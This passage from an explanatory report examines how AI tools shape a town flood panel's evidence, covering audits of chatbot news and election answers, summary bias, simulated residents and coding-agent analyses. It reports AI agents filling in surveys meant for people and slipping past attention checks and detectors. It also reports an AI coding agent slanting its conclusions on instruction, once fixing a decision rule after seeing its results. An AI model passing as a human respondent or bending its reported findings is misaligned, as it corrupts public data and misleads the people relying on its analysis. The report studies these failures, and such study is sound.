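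The journalists did not score a human summary or a page of search results in the same way, so the study shows how far the answers fell short of professional standards, but not whether people would have been better informed without them. Broadcasters also compete with chatbots for audiences, and the EBU used the results to press for regulation. The answers date from mid-2025, and on the BBC's own questions, the share with a significant issue had already fallen from 51% to 37% since a study earlier that year. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), although the models behind these products have changed a great deal since the answers were collected.

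The individual errors are more useful to a panel than the percentages because they show what to look for. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* includes several examples of extraction errors. ChatGPT wrote that there had been seven cases of bird flu in the UK and Europe, when the figure was for the UK alone. Copilot said NATO had 30 member countries, correctly citing a 2023 article that was out of date. ChatGPT also said a French politician lacked "experience" where the source had said preparation. In each case the AI cited a real source or used a real figure, and the answer read well.

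The same thing could easily happen with an engineer's report. The report might say that a wall would protect 90 homes from a flood as high as January's, and the summary might leave out the height of the flood. Requiring the original sentence next to every extracted figure is a useful safeguard. In Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, the chief executive of Elicit, a company that makes AI tools for reading scientific literature, describes a results table where clicking on an entry brings up the quotation behind it. The quotation proves that the words exist, but a staff member may still have to read the paragraph around it to find the condition that limits them.

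Synthesis is harder to check, because its errors often concern how facts fit together. ChatGPT told a Canadian broadcaster's evaluator that escalating tariffs had caused the stock market crash of April 2025. The evaluator replied that the market had reacted to a separate set of tariffs announced on April 2, not to the dispute between the United States and its neighbors. Perplexity said Czech law bans surrogacy, when the law doesn't address it. A synthesis can also leave out a viewpoint, and checking its citations won't reveal the omission. Before opening the AI's summary, someone who has read the file could list the three or four documents that count most against the leading option, then check how the summary covers them.

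### What audits of election answers found

Questions about voting procedures are a good test of the whole process because their official answers vary by place and change often. The flood panel's questions about building permits and insurance rules are similar. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six chatbots in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. They asked 15 ordinary questions for each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, with web search turned on, and compared the answers with ones they had compiled from official sources.

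In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. About 6% were out of date, and about 6% were otherwise wrong. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. Omissions were more common than false statements, and a reader who checked only the statements in an answer would have missed them.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. Every model did worse in Spanish, where the overall rate fell to 55%. The researchers chose states with recent changes or disputes, so these rates are not national averages. They also asked each question only once and reached most of the models through developer connections instead of the public apps. A panel member who looks things up in another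 language may well get a poorer answer than the rest of the panel, and nobody will notice unless the members compare answers.

De la Fuente and colleagues also found no clear relationship between accuracy and the number or type of sources a model cited. The two best models cited sources very differently, and Muse Spark's answers were wrong about equally often whether or not they cited social media. Many links to government sites are therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. The States United Democracy Center examined nearly 1,000 answers from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that the AI products sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

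Other audits report much higher failure rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which the evaluator Forum AI found factual errors in nearly 36% of answers about elections and reported that 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. These results are compatible with the 71% success rate in the other audit, because the two groups asked different questions of partly different models, and an answer can be factually correct but still fail on bias. Reports of AI error rates should therefore state what counted as an error.

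Some people go further and ask a chatbot how to vote. According to Tech Policy Press, one in seven UK voters said before the May 2026 local elections that they were open to using AI to decide, and nearly 5% had already done so. Chatbots will give this advice, often after asking about the person's views, and the article's author got suggestions about candidates after supplying very little information. The article lists invented facts and misread opinions among the risks. Misread opinions are harder to catch, because there is no official page to check a voter's beliefs against. A panel that asks an AI which flood defense to choose has the same problem, since the answer depends on how much the town's residents care about cost, homes and farmland.

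### What a guessing rate counts

When a model can't find or recall a fact, it can say so or give a plausible guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience to measure how often models guess.

Artificial Analysis calculates its "hallucination rate" using only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, which excludes any lucky guesses. The rate is the share of those questions on which the model gave an answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. A rate of 59%, for example, would not mean that 59% of the model's answers were wrong.

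A model with a high rate can therefore make fewer mistakes than one with a low rate, if it knows more. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest, or 59 questions. A second model answers only 400 correctly and gives wrong answers to 11% of the rest, or 66 questions, and admits it doesn't know the other 534. The first model is more useful overall, but when it doesn't know something, more often than not it gives a wrong answer that looks like its right ones, while the second usually says it doesn't know.

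The second habit has advantages for an evidence file, because staff can look up the facts when the model answers "I don't know". The choice of model matters most for obscure facts that even a knowledgeable model is likely to lack, such as the height of a wall in a small town abroad. It should matter less when the AI is given the right document, although the NATO and bird flu examples show that errors still happen then.

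A model that has seen millions of citations can easily guess a believable author, title and journal for a paper that does not exist. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* describes a case in which ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". There was no such article, and the EU has no official policy of that name, so the false reference also introduced a false fact. Fabricated references are among the easiest errors to catch, because anyone can search for the title. They become more dangerous once they appear in a published report, since later authors may copy them without looking for the original.

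### Checking claims with AI

Many people use chatbots to check what they have read elsewhere. In a 2026 poll, 43% of voters who had used or might use AI for political information named fact-checking as a purpose. The newsletter Anchor Change, whose author is also one of Forum AI's experts, described the poll.

AI is fairly good at checking claims that are already notorious. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time on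 average. They were more likely than the search engines to challenge a false story at all. This comparison makes the result more informative than most audits, because a person who doesn't ask a chatbot will probably use a search engine.

De la Fuente and colleagues found a similar pattern. They also asked leading questions built on false or disputed claims about elections, and no model endorsed the claim more than 4% of the time. Gemini and Muse Spark more often failed to take a clear position, in 18% and 22% of cases. An AI scored these answers, and researchers checked 5% of the scores by hand. The models could reject a well-known rumor about voting machines but often left out an ordinary deadline. One likely reason is that journalists and officials have already published rebuttals of the rumor, while the deadline may appear on a single county web page. A false claim about a town's flood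 plans may also have no published rebuttal for a model to find.

In its own monitoring, NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers to news questions in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). The test with NPR came a year later and used different questions, so comparing the two doesn't show whether chatbots have improved since.

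Community Notes, on the social network X, lets users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate them. The selection method uses past ratings to estimate which users tend to disagree with each other, and it favors notes that both sides find helpful over notes that have the most support. If 80 supporters of the flood wall liked a note and no opponents did, it would probably stay hidden, while a note that 30 people on each side liked would have a good chance of appearing. This makes it harder for one camp to take over the system. But because the method tests for agreement across camps rather than for truth, an accurate note on a divisive subject may never appear.

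The main bottleneck is that people have to write the notes, which AI can do much faster. In an October 2025 talk, the head of Elicit reported that the system had accepted its first AI-written note. One accepted note shows that this is possible, but judging whether AI writes good notes also requires knowing how many it submitted, how many of those appeared, and how many of the notes that appeared were accurate when checked by someone outside the system.

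The talk also suggested automating the voting, so that every post could have a note. That seems riskier than automating the writing, because a thousand AI raters built on one or two models would make correlated errors, so their agreement would add little evidence. A panel could have AI draft notes on its evidence file and ask members who favor different options to rate them.

### Planted content

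A chatbot that searches the web builds its answer from what it finds, so people can influence the answer by publishing pages for it to find. This works best where reliable information is scarce. De la Fuente and colleagues call such a gap a data void and cite earlier research by their institute on how hostile actors exploit these gaps. The flood panel's question falls in a data void. If a company that sells flood walls publishes twenty articles about its product and nobody else has written anything, an AI asked about that product has little else to draw on, even if everything in the articles is true. Honest publishers can influence answers this way too, and the audit advises election officials to keep their pages current and make them easy for AI systems to read.

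Planted material sometimes reaches chatbots' answers. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported a case in July 2026. But researchers have measured only part of the problem. Tests like the one by NPR and NewsGuard use a known falsehood and measure how often chatbots repeat it. They don't show how often an ordinary question leads to planted pages, or whether the chatbot would have answered correctly without those pages. Testing the latter would require comparing answers from before and after the pages appeared. The tests also use falsehoods prominent enough for a monitoring company to have noticed, which are the ones a chatbot can most easily find corrections for.

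### Tracing claims to their sources

The simplest check is to open the cited page, which shows whether it exists, whether it contains the claim, its date, and any conditions attached to the claim. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Asking the same AI whether its citation is correct is a poor substitute, because it may repeat the original mistake.

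If a panel with 200 cited claims and two staff members doesn't have time to open every link, it should check every claim that could change the decision, plus a random sample of the others. If 20 of the 200 were wrong, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 97% of the time. If only two were wrong, it would include one or both just 28% of the time. A sample with no errors is therefore decent evidence about the claims as a whole, but it doesn't show that any particular unchecked claim is correct.

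Next, staff should trace important claims back to whoever first made them. An AI may cite a news article that quotes a press release that summarizes an engineer's report, and details can disappear at each step. Five articles that all draw on the same press release count as one source. Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* proposes software that would show where any claim came from and how robust it is. The software is still a design sketch, so for now staff will have to do much of the tracing themselves. For a local question, phoning the town that built the wall may be the quickest method.

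Searching with more than one tool finds some of the reports that each one misses, and the overlap between the results gives a rough idea of how many are still missing. Suppose one search finds 40 relevant reports, another finds 30, and 24 appear in both. The second search found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all relevant reports, there are 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 in total. The two searches together found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46, so about four are probably missing.

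The estimate depends on the searches being independent. Two chatbots that rely on the same search engine will find many of the same pages and miss many of the same ones. If the overlap were 29 instead of 24, the calculation would give a total of about 41, the number the two searches found, and the panel would wrongly conclude that it had everything. Pairing a chatbot with a library database works better than using two chatbots, and a member can add a third search by asking an engineer for the five reports everyone in the field knows.

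For each claim, the file should record who opened the source and when. It should also list the searches the panel ran and the tools it used for them. Some of the students that Ribeiro and Hida observed switched to personal AI accounts when the shared ones stopped working well, and the researchers had no record of what the students asked on those accounts. A panel member who looks something up at home on a private account leaves the same gap, so the panel should ask members to hand in the question and the answer with whatever they found.

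## Recording what people think

The flood panel also needs evidence that no search will find, such as what residents saw in January, what worries them about a wall, and what they would give up to avoid another flood. Members' own views belong in the file too. AI can affect what gets recorded when it helps people write, condenses what they wrote, or answers in their place. Mistakes here are harder to catch than a wrong figure from an engineer's report, because only the residents themselves can confirm what they think.

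### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on AI writing help. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest saw suggested text from the language model GPT-3 whenever they paused, and could accept it word by word. Without telling them, the researchers had set the model to argue that social media is good for society when helping one group and bad when helping the other.

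People who wrote with the favorable model were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical model had an equally large effect in the other direction. Convenience explains part of this, because the people who finished fastest shifted most toward the model's view. But those who spent four to six minutes on their five sentences shifted too. In a survey afterward, 45% of those who had used the favorable model said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

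Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the model and 30% of those who disagreed found its suggestions unbalanced. The survey followed soon after the writing, so the experiment doesn't show how long the change lasted. An ordinary assistant may also have less effect than the slanted one in the experiment.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people who had just done a similar task. They replayed each person's session so the person could say what they were thinking at each step. People usually start writing by recalling what they know. Here, an AI suggestion appeared when participants paused to think, so they read and judged it instead. One participant said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Many accepted whatever they didn't disagree with, then added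 examples from their own lives. A participant who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media ended up writing about fake news and harassment, because the suggestions "weren't wrong". Others rejected a suggestion but then wrote a rebuttal to it, so it still determined their topic.

Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing. The writers felt in control because they could delete anything, but they had no say in which ideas the AI offered them.

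The researchers then analyzed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People who saw at least one suggestion about a topic had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it, which would raise a topic's chance of coming up from 20% to about 50%. In the words people typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise the same topic's chance from 20% to about 29%. Part of this association comes from writers influencing the suggestions, because the assistant continued whatever the writer had begun, and someone who mentioned bullying would get suggestions about bullying. But that can't explain all of it, because the 2023 experiment assigned the two assistants at random and their users wrote about clearly different topics.

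A resident who opens the panel's comment form to describe a flooded basement could therefore end up writing about property values. The simplest safeguard is to collect a few sentences or a voice recording before any AI help appears, and keep that first version. Bhat and colleagues also advise designers to use inline suggestions only when the writer's direction is clear, and put ideas that might change the topic in a sidebar. They did not test either design.

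### How AI changes the impression a writer makes

AI writing help can mislead the panel about a resident's opinion even when it doesn't change that opinion. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured this in five studies, reported in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In the main study, 1,501 UK adults each rated their agreement with three political proposals, and for each proposal they listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. An AI model then wrote a paragraph from the rating, the list or the full text, and the participant could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs and preferred them to their own 63% of the time.

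About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. On 100-point scales, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident with AI help, and their paragraphs seemed 23.4 points more informative. The writers also seemed less angry, more optimistic, better educated and much more likely to be native English speakers.

The AI versions also made writers seem more alike, a kind of homogenization that a panel could easily miss. Writers whose own paragraphs had seemed unsure gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who had already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. A resident with real doubts about the wall could therefore sound about as sure as a neighbor who is certain.

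The distortion was hard to remove. Warning writers about it had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or chose the AI's version. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position reduced the exaggeration only from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Generating several drafts and using trained models to pick the one likely to distort least cut it to 3.4 points. But the share of writers who preferred the AI's version then fell from 59% to 49%. Readers tend to see clear, confident writers as more extreme, so toning down the extremity also removes some of the clarity that writers like.

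These impressions affected readers' behavior. In a game with real money, readers entrusted an average of 1.56 pence more, out of 20, to writers who had used AI. AI paragraphs also shifted readers' opinions 1.41 points further than human ones did. This advantage was 2.87 points where AI changed readers' impressions most, and undetectable where it changed them least. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the distortion itself makes the text more persuasive. Another explanation is that AI changes weak writing most, and weak writing is easier to make more persuasive.

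The participants were paid volunteers using mid-2025 models, and someone whose house is at risk may edit more carefully than they did. Banning AI help would also be unfair to residents who find writing difficult or are using a second language. A better approach is to have everyone rate their support for each option from 0 to 100 before they write. The panel can then take the strength of a view from the rating and the reasons from the text. Residents who want help should give the AI a full draft, because the average distortion was 4.8 points when the AI rewrote a paragraph and 10.5 when it wrote from a rating alone.

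### Who drops out of a summary

If 900 residents send comments, most panel members will read only a summary. That summary should report disagreement accurately, unlike the statements the Habermas Machine drafts to win agreement.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarized 3,000 opinions that Americans had written about ten public questions. The researchers trained a smaller model on 3,600 human evaluations to score how well a summary represented each person's opinion, from 0 to 1. To study minorities, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether their view differed from most people's. The summaries represented those who said yes less well, with scores up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on how AI changes life. Opinions that software picked out as unusual also scored lower, by 0.03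 to 0.04 on average. When the researchers picked groups of the same size at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the small size of the minority groups doesn't explain the result.

The bias is consistent but small on average, and the scoring model's scores correlate only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48). Some gap is also expected, since a short summary has less room for views that few people hold. The more serious concern for the panel is that a small average gap can hide the complete loss of a single comment, perhaps the only one to mention the water meadow. Residents can't be relied on to flag such comments themselves, because many people with unusual opinions didn't know they were unusual. The people who felt they were in a minority and the people whose opinions were unusual overlapped by less than 10%.

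In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) asked whether how well a summary represents a speaker depends on things that shouldn't matter. Five models summarized 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the result with the original speech.

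Speaking order had a large effect in every model except GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude models favored early speakers, while two small open models favored late ones and left out many in the middle. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention made no difference, but it helped to summarize each speech separately under fixed headings (issue, position, argument and proposal) and then combine the results heading by heading.

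This method did not remove the other two biases. Models represented speakers less accurately when the speakers used a language with less text online, even if the models worked from official English translations. However, the sample included few speeches in the rarest languages. Most models also included more of what left-of-center speakers had said. This gap between parties arose mainly because models omitted points rather than misrepresenting them. One small model had been leaving out so many speakers from every party that the gap became measurable only after the researchers reduced the effect of speaking order.

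*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no meaningful effect of order. The material may explain why Cunningham and colleagues, who looked for each named speaker, got a different result. Short answers to one question often repeat each other, so a view lost from the middle of the set may appear elsewhere in it.

A summary can also include everyone but change the tone. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) give the example of a news story about a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat in South African burgers and sausages. The human-written summary reported the finding, while an AI summary described a country "hit by a growing scandal". Across 27 systems, the larger models often added this kind of interpretation more frequently than human writers did, especially in political news. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias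 in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) found that the sentiment changed in about 22% of summaries, mostly to or from neutral. Reversals between positive and negative were rare. Both studies tested systems from 2024 or earlier and used AI for most of the labeling, so the rates for current models may be quite different. A panel can check for this by asking a few residents whether they accept the summary's description of their comments.

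### A hundred comments in twenty sentences

Suppose the panel receives 100 comments on a proposed wall, 88 in favor and 12 against. An AI summary has 19 sentences about the supporters and one about the opponents: "Some residents were concerned about the cost."

The opponents wrote 12 of the 100 comments but got 1 of the summary's 20 sentences. A proportional summary would have given them 2.4 sentences, so this one under-represents them by about 58%. The supporters got 19 sentences for their 88 comments, about 2.6 times as much space per comment.

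A reader can't tell from the summary how many people took each position or gave each reason, because "some residents" could mean three people or 40. To find out, someone has to number the comments, label each with its position and main reason, and count the labels.

| Position and main reason | Comments | Sentences in the summary | Proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the wall: it protects homes | 61 | 13 | 12.2 |
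| For the wall: it lowers insurance costs | 27 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Against: it pushes water downstream | 5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Against: it costs too much | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Against: use the water meadow instead | 3 | 0 | 0.6 |

The count shows that the complaint about cost got slightly more than its share, while the other two objections disappeared. Asking the AI for "more on the opposing side" might produce two more sentences about cost, which would fix the proportions without restoring the missing objections. A better rule is to include every distinct reason at least once, with the number of people who gave it and their comment numbers. Strict proportionality is a poor goal for evidence anyway, because the panel learns more from three comments about the meadow than from the sixty-first comment about protecting homes.

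AI can label the comments, and if there are 100, a person can check every label in an afternoon. If there are 5,000, someone could label a random sample of 200 by hand. If 12% of all the comments were against the wall, the figure would fall between 7.5% and 16.5% in about 95% of such samples, which is enough to show that 5% is too low. But the sample would probably miss a reason that only three people gave, so the panel should also have the AI list every distinct reason it finds, with comment numbers that members can look up.

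Even a perfect count describes only the people who wrote in, and they may live closer to the river or feel more strongly than their neighbors. The panel needs a survey to learn what the whole town thinks.

### Simulated residents

Surveys take time and money, so the panel may be tempted to ask a model instead. A simulated respondent is a language model that is given a description of a person, such as their age, job and politics, and answers questions as that person. Repeating this with several hundred descriptions produces results that look like those of a survey. Unlike an AI delegate that votes on someone's behalf, a simulated respondent doesn't represent a real person who could correct its answers.

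Simulated answers are sometimes close to real ones. *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* cites one study in which models reproduced the answer patterns of many groups of people, and another in which they matched participants' answers about as well as the participants matched their own two weeks later. The paper itself uses simulated answers cautiously, as starting data for a questionnaire that picks each question based on earlier answers and had no real users yet.

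Results depend on the information the model is given about each person. *Simulating Public Opinion* argues that demographic traits alone often can't capture people's opinions, and that adding their attitudes and moral values helps. But a panel that has collected residents' attitudes has done much of the work of a real survey.

A more persistent problem is lost variety. A review, *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*, reports that simulated answers can follow broad human patterns but vary less than people's answers. Dong and Yakura's simulated writers had the same weakness. Suppose half the town rates the wall 10 out of 100 and the other half rates it 90, for an average of 50. Simulated residents who all answer between 45 and 55 would get the average right but make a divided town look indifferent.

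Simulated residents are still useful for finding confusing questions in a draft survey or preparing for likely objections. Before using them for anything more, the panel should test them on a question the town has already answered, preferably one whose results the model can't have seen in training. The panel should compare the spread of simulated and real answers as well as the averages.

### Replaying human discussions with AI

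Some researchers go further and simulate whole discussions. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) tests how realistic these simulations are by replaying 100 online chats in which groups of people worked on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which of four cards must be turned over to test a rule. Shao created one AI agent for each participant, gave it that person's initial answer, and let the agents discuss the puzzle without seeing the human chat.

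In the 45 groups where every person had posted, 51.1% of the human discussions ended with everyone giving the same answer. When agents replayed those groups, the figure was 85.2% with a model in its ordinary chat mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode, which is 34 and 44 percentage points higher. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results. The comparison planned in advance used all 100 groups and had larger gaps, of 62 and 72 points, but it was less fair because about a fifth of the human participants never posted and the scoring kept their old answers, which made human agreement look rarer. A third comparison, based only on answers that people had submitted, again gave gaps of about 34 and 44 points.

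Agreement among the agents was a poor sign that they were right. The puzzle is famous, so Shao also tested a version that replaced its letters and numbers with ordinary words, to make the standard answer harder to recall. On that version, 98.7% of groups in reasoning mode still agreed on an answer, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong one. In chat mode on the original puzzle, letting agents see each other's messages raised full agreement from 31% to 87% and agreement on a wrong answer from 4.7% to 32%.

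A panel that simulated its public meeting might therefore expect far more agreement than the real meeting would produce. It couldn't correct for this by subtracting 34 points, because the error may reverse on a different subject. In a small trial based on 20 students' discussions of AI in hiring, a question with no right answer, the agents changed their opinions less readily than the students had. The main evidence comes from one puzzle and one DeepSeek model, with a partial check on a second model.

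Shao recommends comparing simulated groups with real groups that were not used to tune the simulation. Shao also recommends reporting how many people and agents stayed silent, distinguishing agreement on right answers from agreement on wrong ones, and trying more than one kind of task. A flood panel is unlikely to have the data for this, so it can use a simulated meeting to rehearse the agenda but should keep the result out of the record of what residents think.

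### AI agents that answer surveys

A survey of real people can also contain unsolicited AI answers. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an autonomous AI agent that completes online surveys. According to *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026), the agent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, such as a question that tells people to select a particular answer. Survey designers created these checks to catch people who weren't reading the questions, so they rarely catch an AI agent, which reads all of them.

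A small number of AI answers can change a close result. Suppose 475 residents answer the panel's survey and 228 of them, or 48%, support the wall. If someone adds 25 AI responses that all support it, support rises to 253 out of 500, or 50.6%, and the panel would wrongly report that most residents who answered support the wall.

Researchers disagree about how often AI answers surveys meant for people. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish between a person who asks a chatbot for help with an answer, a person who gives an agent a survey link to complete, and an agent that maintains its own account with a survey company. They argue that Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey it has been given. Maintaining an account is harder because survey companies check identities and look for suspicious behavior over time.

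Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that supports this more reassuring view. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies appeared to come from a machine, but on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, about 16% of 400 responses did. The suspicious answers were mostly of poor quality, which suggests old-fashioned scripted bots rather than current chatbots, since the chatbots did better than people on nearly all the study's quality measures.

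The study has a conflict of interest. Prolific, which recruits survey participants, paid for it and built the detection tool, which outside researchers can't test. A Prolific employee led the study and also co-wrote the reply to Westwood, so the study and the reply aren't independent. The tool correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by five AI systems and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. That is good evidence that it recognizes those five systems, but weaker evidence that it would catch an agent built to evade it. The low rate is plausible for well-run survey companies at the time, but it could rise quickly as agents become easier to use.

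Other detection results are less encouraging. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that detectors could identify answers written entirely by AI and some of those revised by AI, but performed close to chance when an agent completed the survey as a fictional person. Adding a check of four behavioral cues across each respondent's answers raised the average detection score in those cases from 0.61 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.75 means that, given one real resident and one agent, the check would rate the resident as more likely to be the agent a quarter of the time. It is therefore too unreliable to justify throwing out anyone's answers.

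Asking respondents about AI use catches some agents. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports 270 attempts by agents to take surveys. Google's Gemini agent refused in all 90 of its attempts because the consent form called for authentic human responses. Perplexity's agent completed seven of 30 attempts in one set, and each time selected the statement that it could not guarantee it would avoid using AI. An agent built to deceive would presumably answer differently.

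People who get help from a chatbot may be a more common problem than agents working alone. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Trying to copy or paste doesn't prove that someone used AI, but if many of these participants did, their answers would probably sound more confident and more alike than their opinions are.

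Unlike researchers who recruit strangers online, a town has its residents' addresses. The panel can mail each household a single-use code so that nobody can submit hundreds of responses. A resident could still give the code to an AI agent, so interviewers should also put the same questions to a random sample of households by phone or in person. Sixty interviews would measure support for the wall only to within about 13 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a badly contaminated survey but not to detect the 25 added responses in the example. Interviewers can also ask people to explain their answers aloud and write down the explanations word for word.

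## Drawing conclusions from the evidence

The flood panel now has a file of reports, figures and residents' views, and must work out what follows from it. This stage, inference, involves three tasks. Analyzing data might mean using insurance claims from 40 towns to estimate whether flood walls reduced losses. Forecasting means estimating the probability of an event, such as another flood within five years. Weighing arguments means judging a claim like "a wall will encourage people to build behind it", which no test can settle before the panel has to report. AI's record differs a good deal across these tasks, as do the ways to check its work.

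### The same analysis, forty times

Competent analysts can draw different conclusions from the same data. In a study by Breznau and colleagues, 73 research teams tested whether more immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the same question to two AI agents that write and run their own analysis code. Claude Code used Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model and Codex used OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times, with no human help and no memory of its other runs. Every run produced a plan, code, estimates and a written conclusion. The researchers compared these with the work of 20 human teams drawn at random from the 73.

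They looked separately at two layers. The design layer consists of choices about method, such as which countries to include, how to measure immigration and which statistical technique to use. In the verdict layer, analysts turn the estimates into a claim, such as "the hypothesis is supported". Variety is useful in the design layer because it shows whether the answer depends on the method, but in the verdict layer the same freedom lets an analyst pick a conclusion after seeing the results.

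| | 20 human teams | Claude Code, 20 runs | Codex, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate analyses run | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Share finding no clear effect | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Typical similarity of two analyses in the group | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Conclusions supporting the hypothesis | 8 of 72 (nearly all the original teams) | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Similarity here is the number of method choices two analyses share, divided by the number of different choices made across both. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' variety and Claude Code exceeded it. That seems to overstate Codex's variety, because its analyses were much more alike than the humans' were. Claude Code's analyses were about as varied as the humans', and there were three times as many of them. The result is still better than the experiments on brainstorming and metaphors would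 suggest.

The agents did share some habits. Their analyses resembled each other's (0.55) more than they resembled the humans' (0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex). A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, but only 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's did. A panel that used both agents could get a wide range of methods but still have both agents leave out the same countries. It would also have to run the agents repeatedly to see this variety. Three of the Codex runs stopped after two analyses.

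In a second experiment, the agents tried to reproduce 72 results from a published paper on the same subject. With the original code, they matched all but one figure, which the paper had marked inconsistently. With only a description of the methods, Claude Code got the direction and statistical significance right 69% of the time and Codex 78%, but they almost never matched the exact figures. Much of the difference came from choices the paper hadn't mentioned, such as how to treat people who gave no income. The panel should ask for the code behind any analysis it relies on, whoever wrote it.

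### Same estimates, opposite verdicts

To see whether the agents could be steered, Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the 20 runs with two changes to the instructions. One version told the agent it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. This changed some of the methods but had no detectable effect on the estimates. Verdicts in favor rose from 2 to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be chance. The human teams that opposed immigration had reported somewhat more negative effects than the neutral teams.

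The other version told the agent to try different defensible methods and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". Claude Code then supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. The share of its estimates showing a clear negative effect rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Codex went from 3 supporting verdicts to 5, which could also be due to chance. Checking only the estimates would have suggested that the instruction did almost nothing, even though Claude Code's conclusions made the evidence look strong.

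The researchers attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule states in advance which results would count as support, for example "at least four of six estimates are negative and statistically significant". Under the ordinary instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans had one, and 10 of its conclusions quoted one. Under the instruction to find support, 8 plans had a rule and only 2 conclusions quoted one. At least 10 of the other 12 runs concluded that the hypothesis was supported.

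That explanation is incomplete, though. If 18 runs supported the hypothesis and only 12 lacked a rule, at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule also supported the hypothesis. Under the ordinary instructions, none of the 11 runs with a rule supported it. A rule therefore gave little protection when the agent wrote it after being told which answer to find. In one run, Claude Code committed to a rule that cited results it already had.

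This evidence comes from one research question, and the large effect appeared in only one of two agents. That agent was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that agents slant conclusions on their own. But people often give similar instructions without thinking of them as biased, as when a council officer asks an AI to "pull together the case for the wall from these claims data". People's conclusions can also differ from what their results support. In the study by Breznau and colleagues, the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in teams' conclusions.

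### A decision rule for the flood panel

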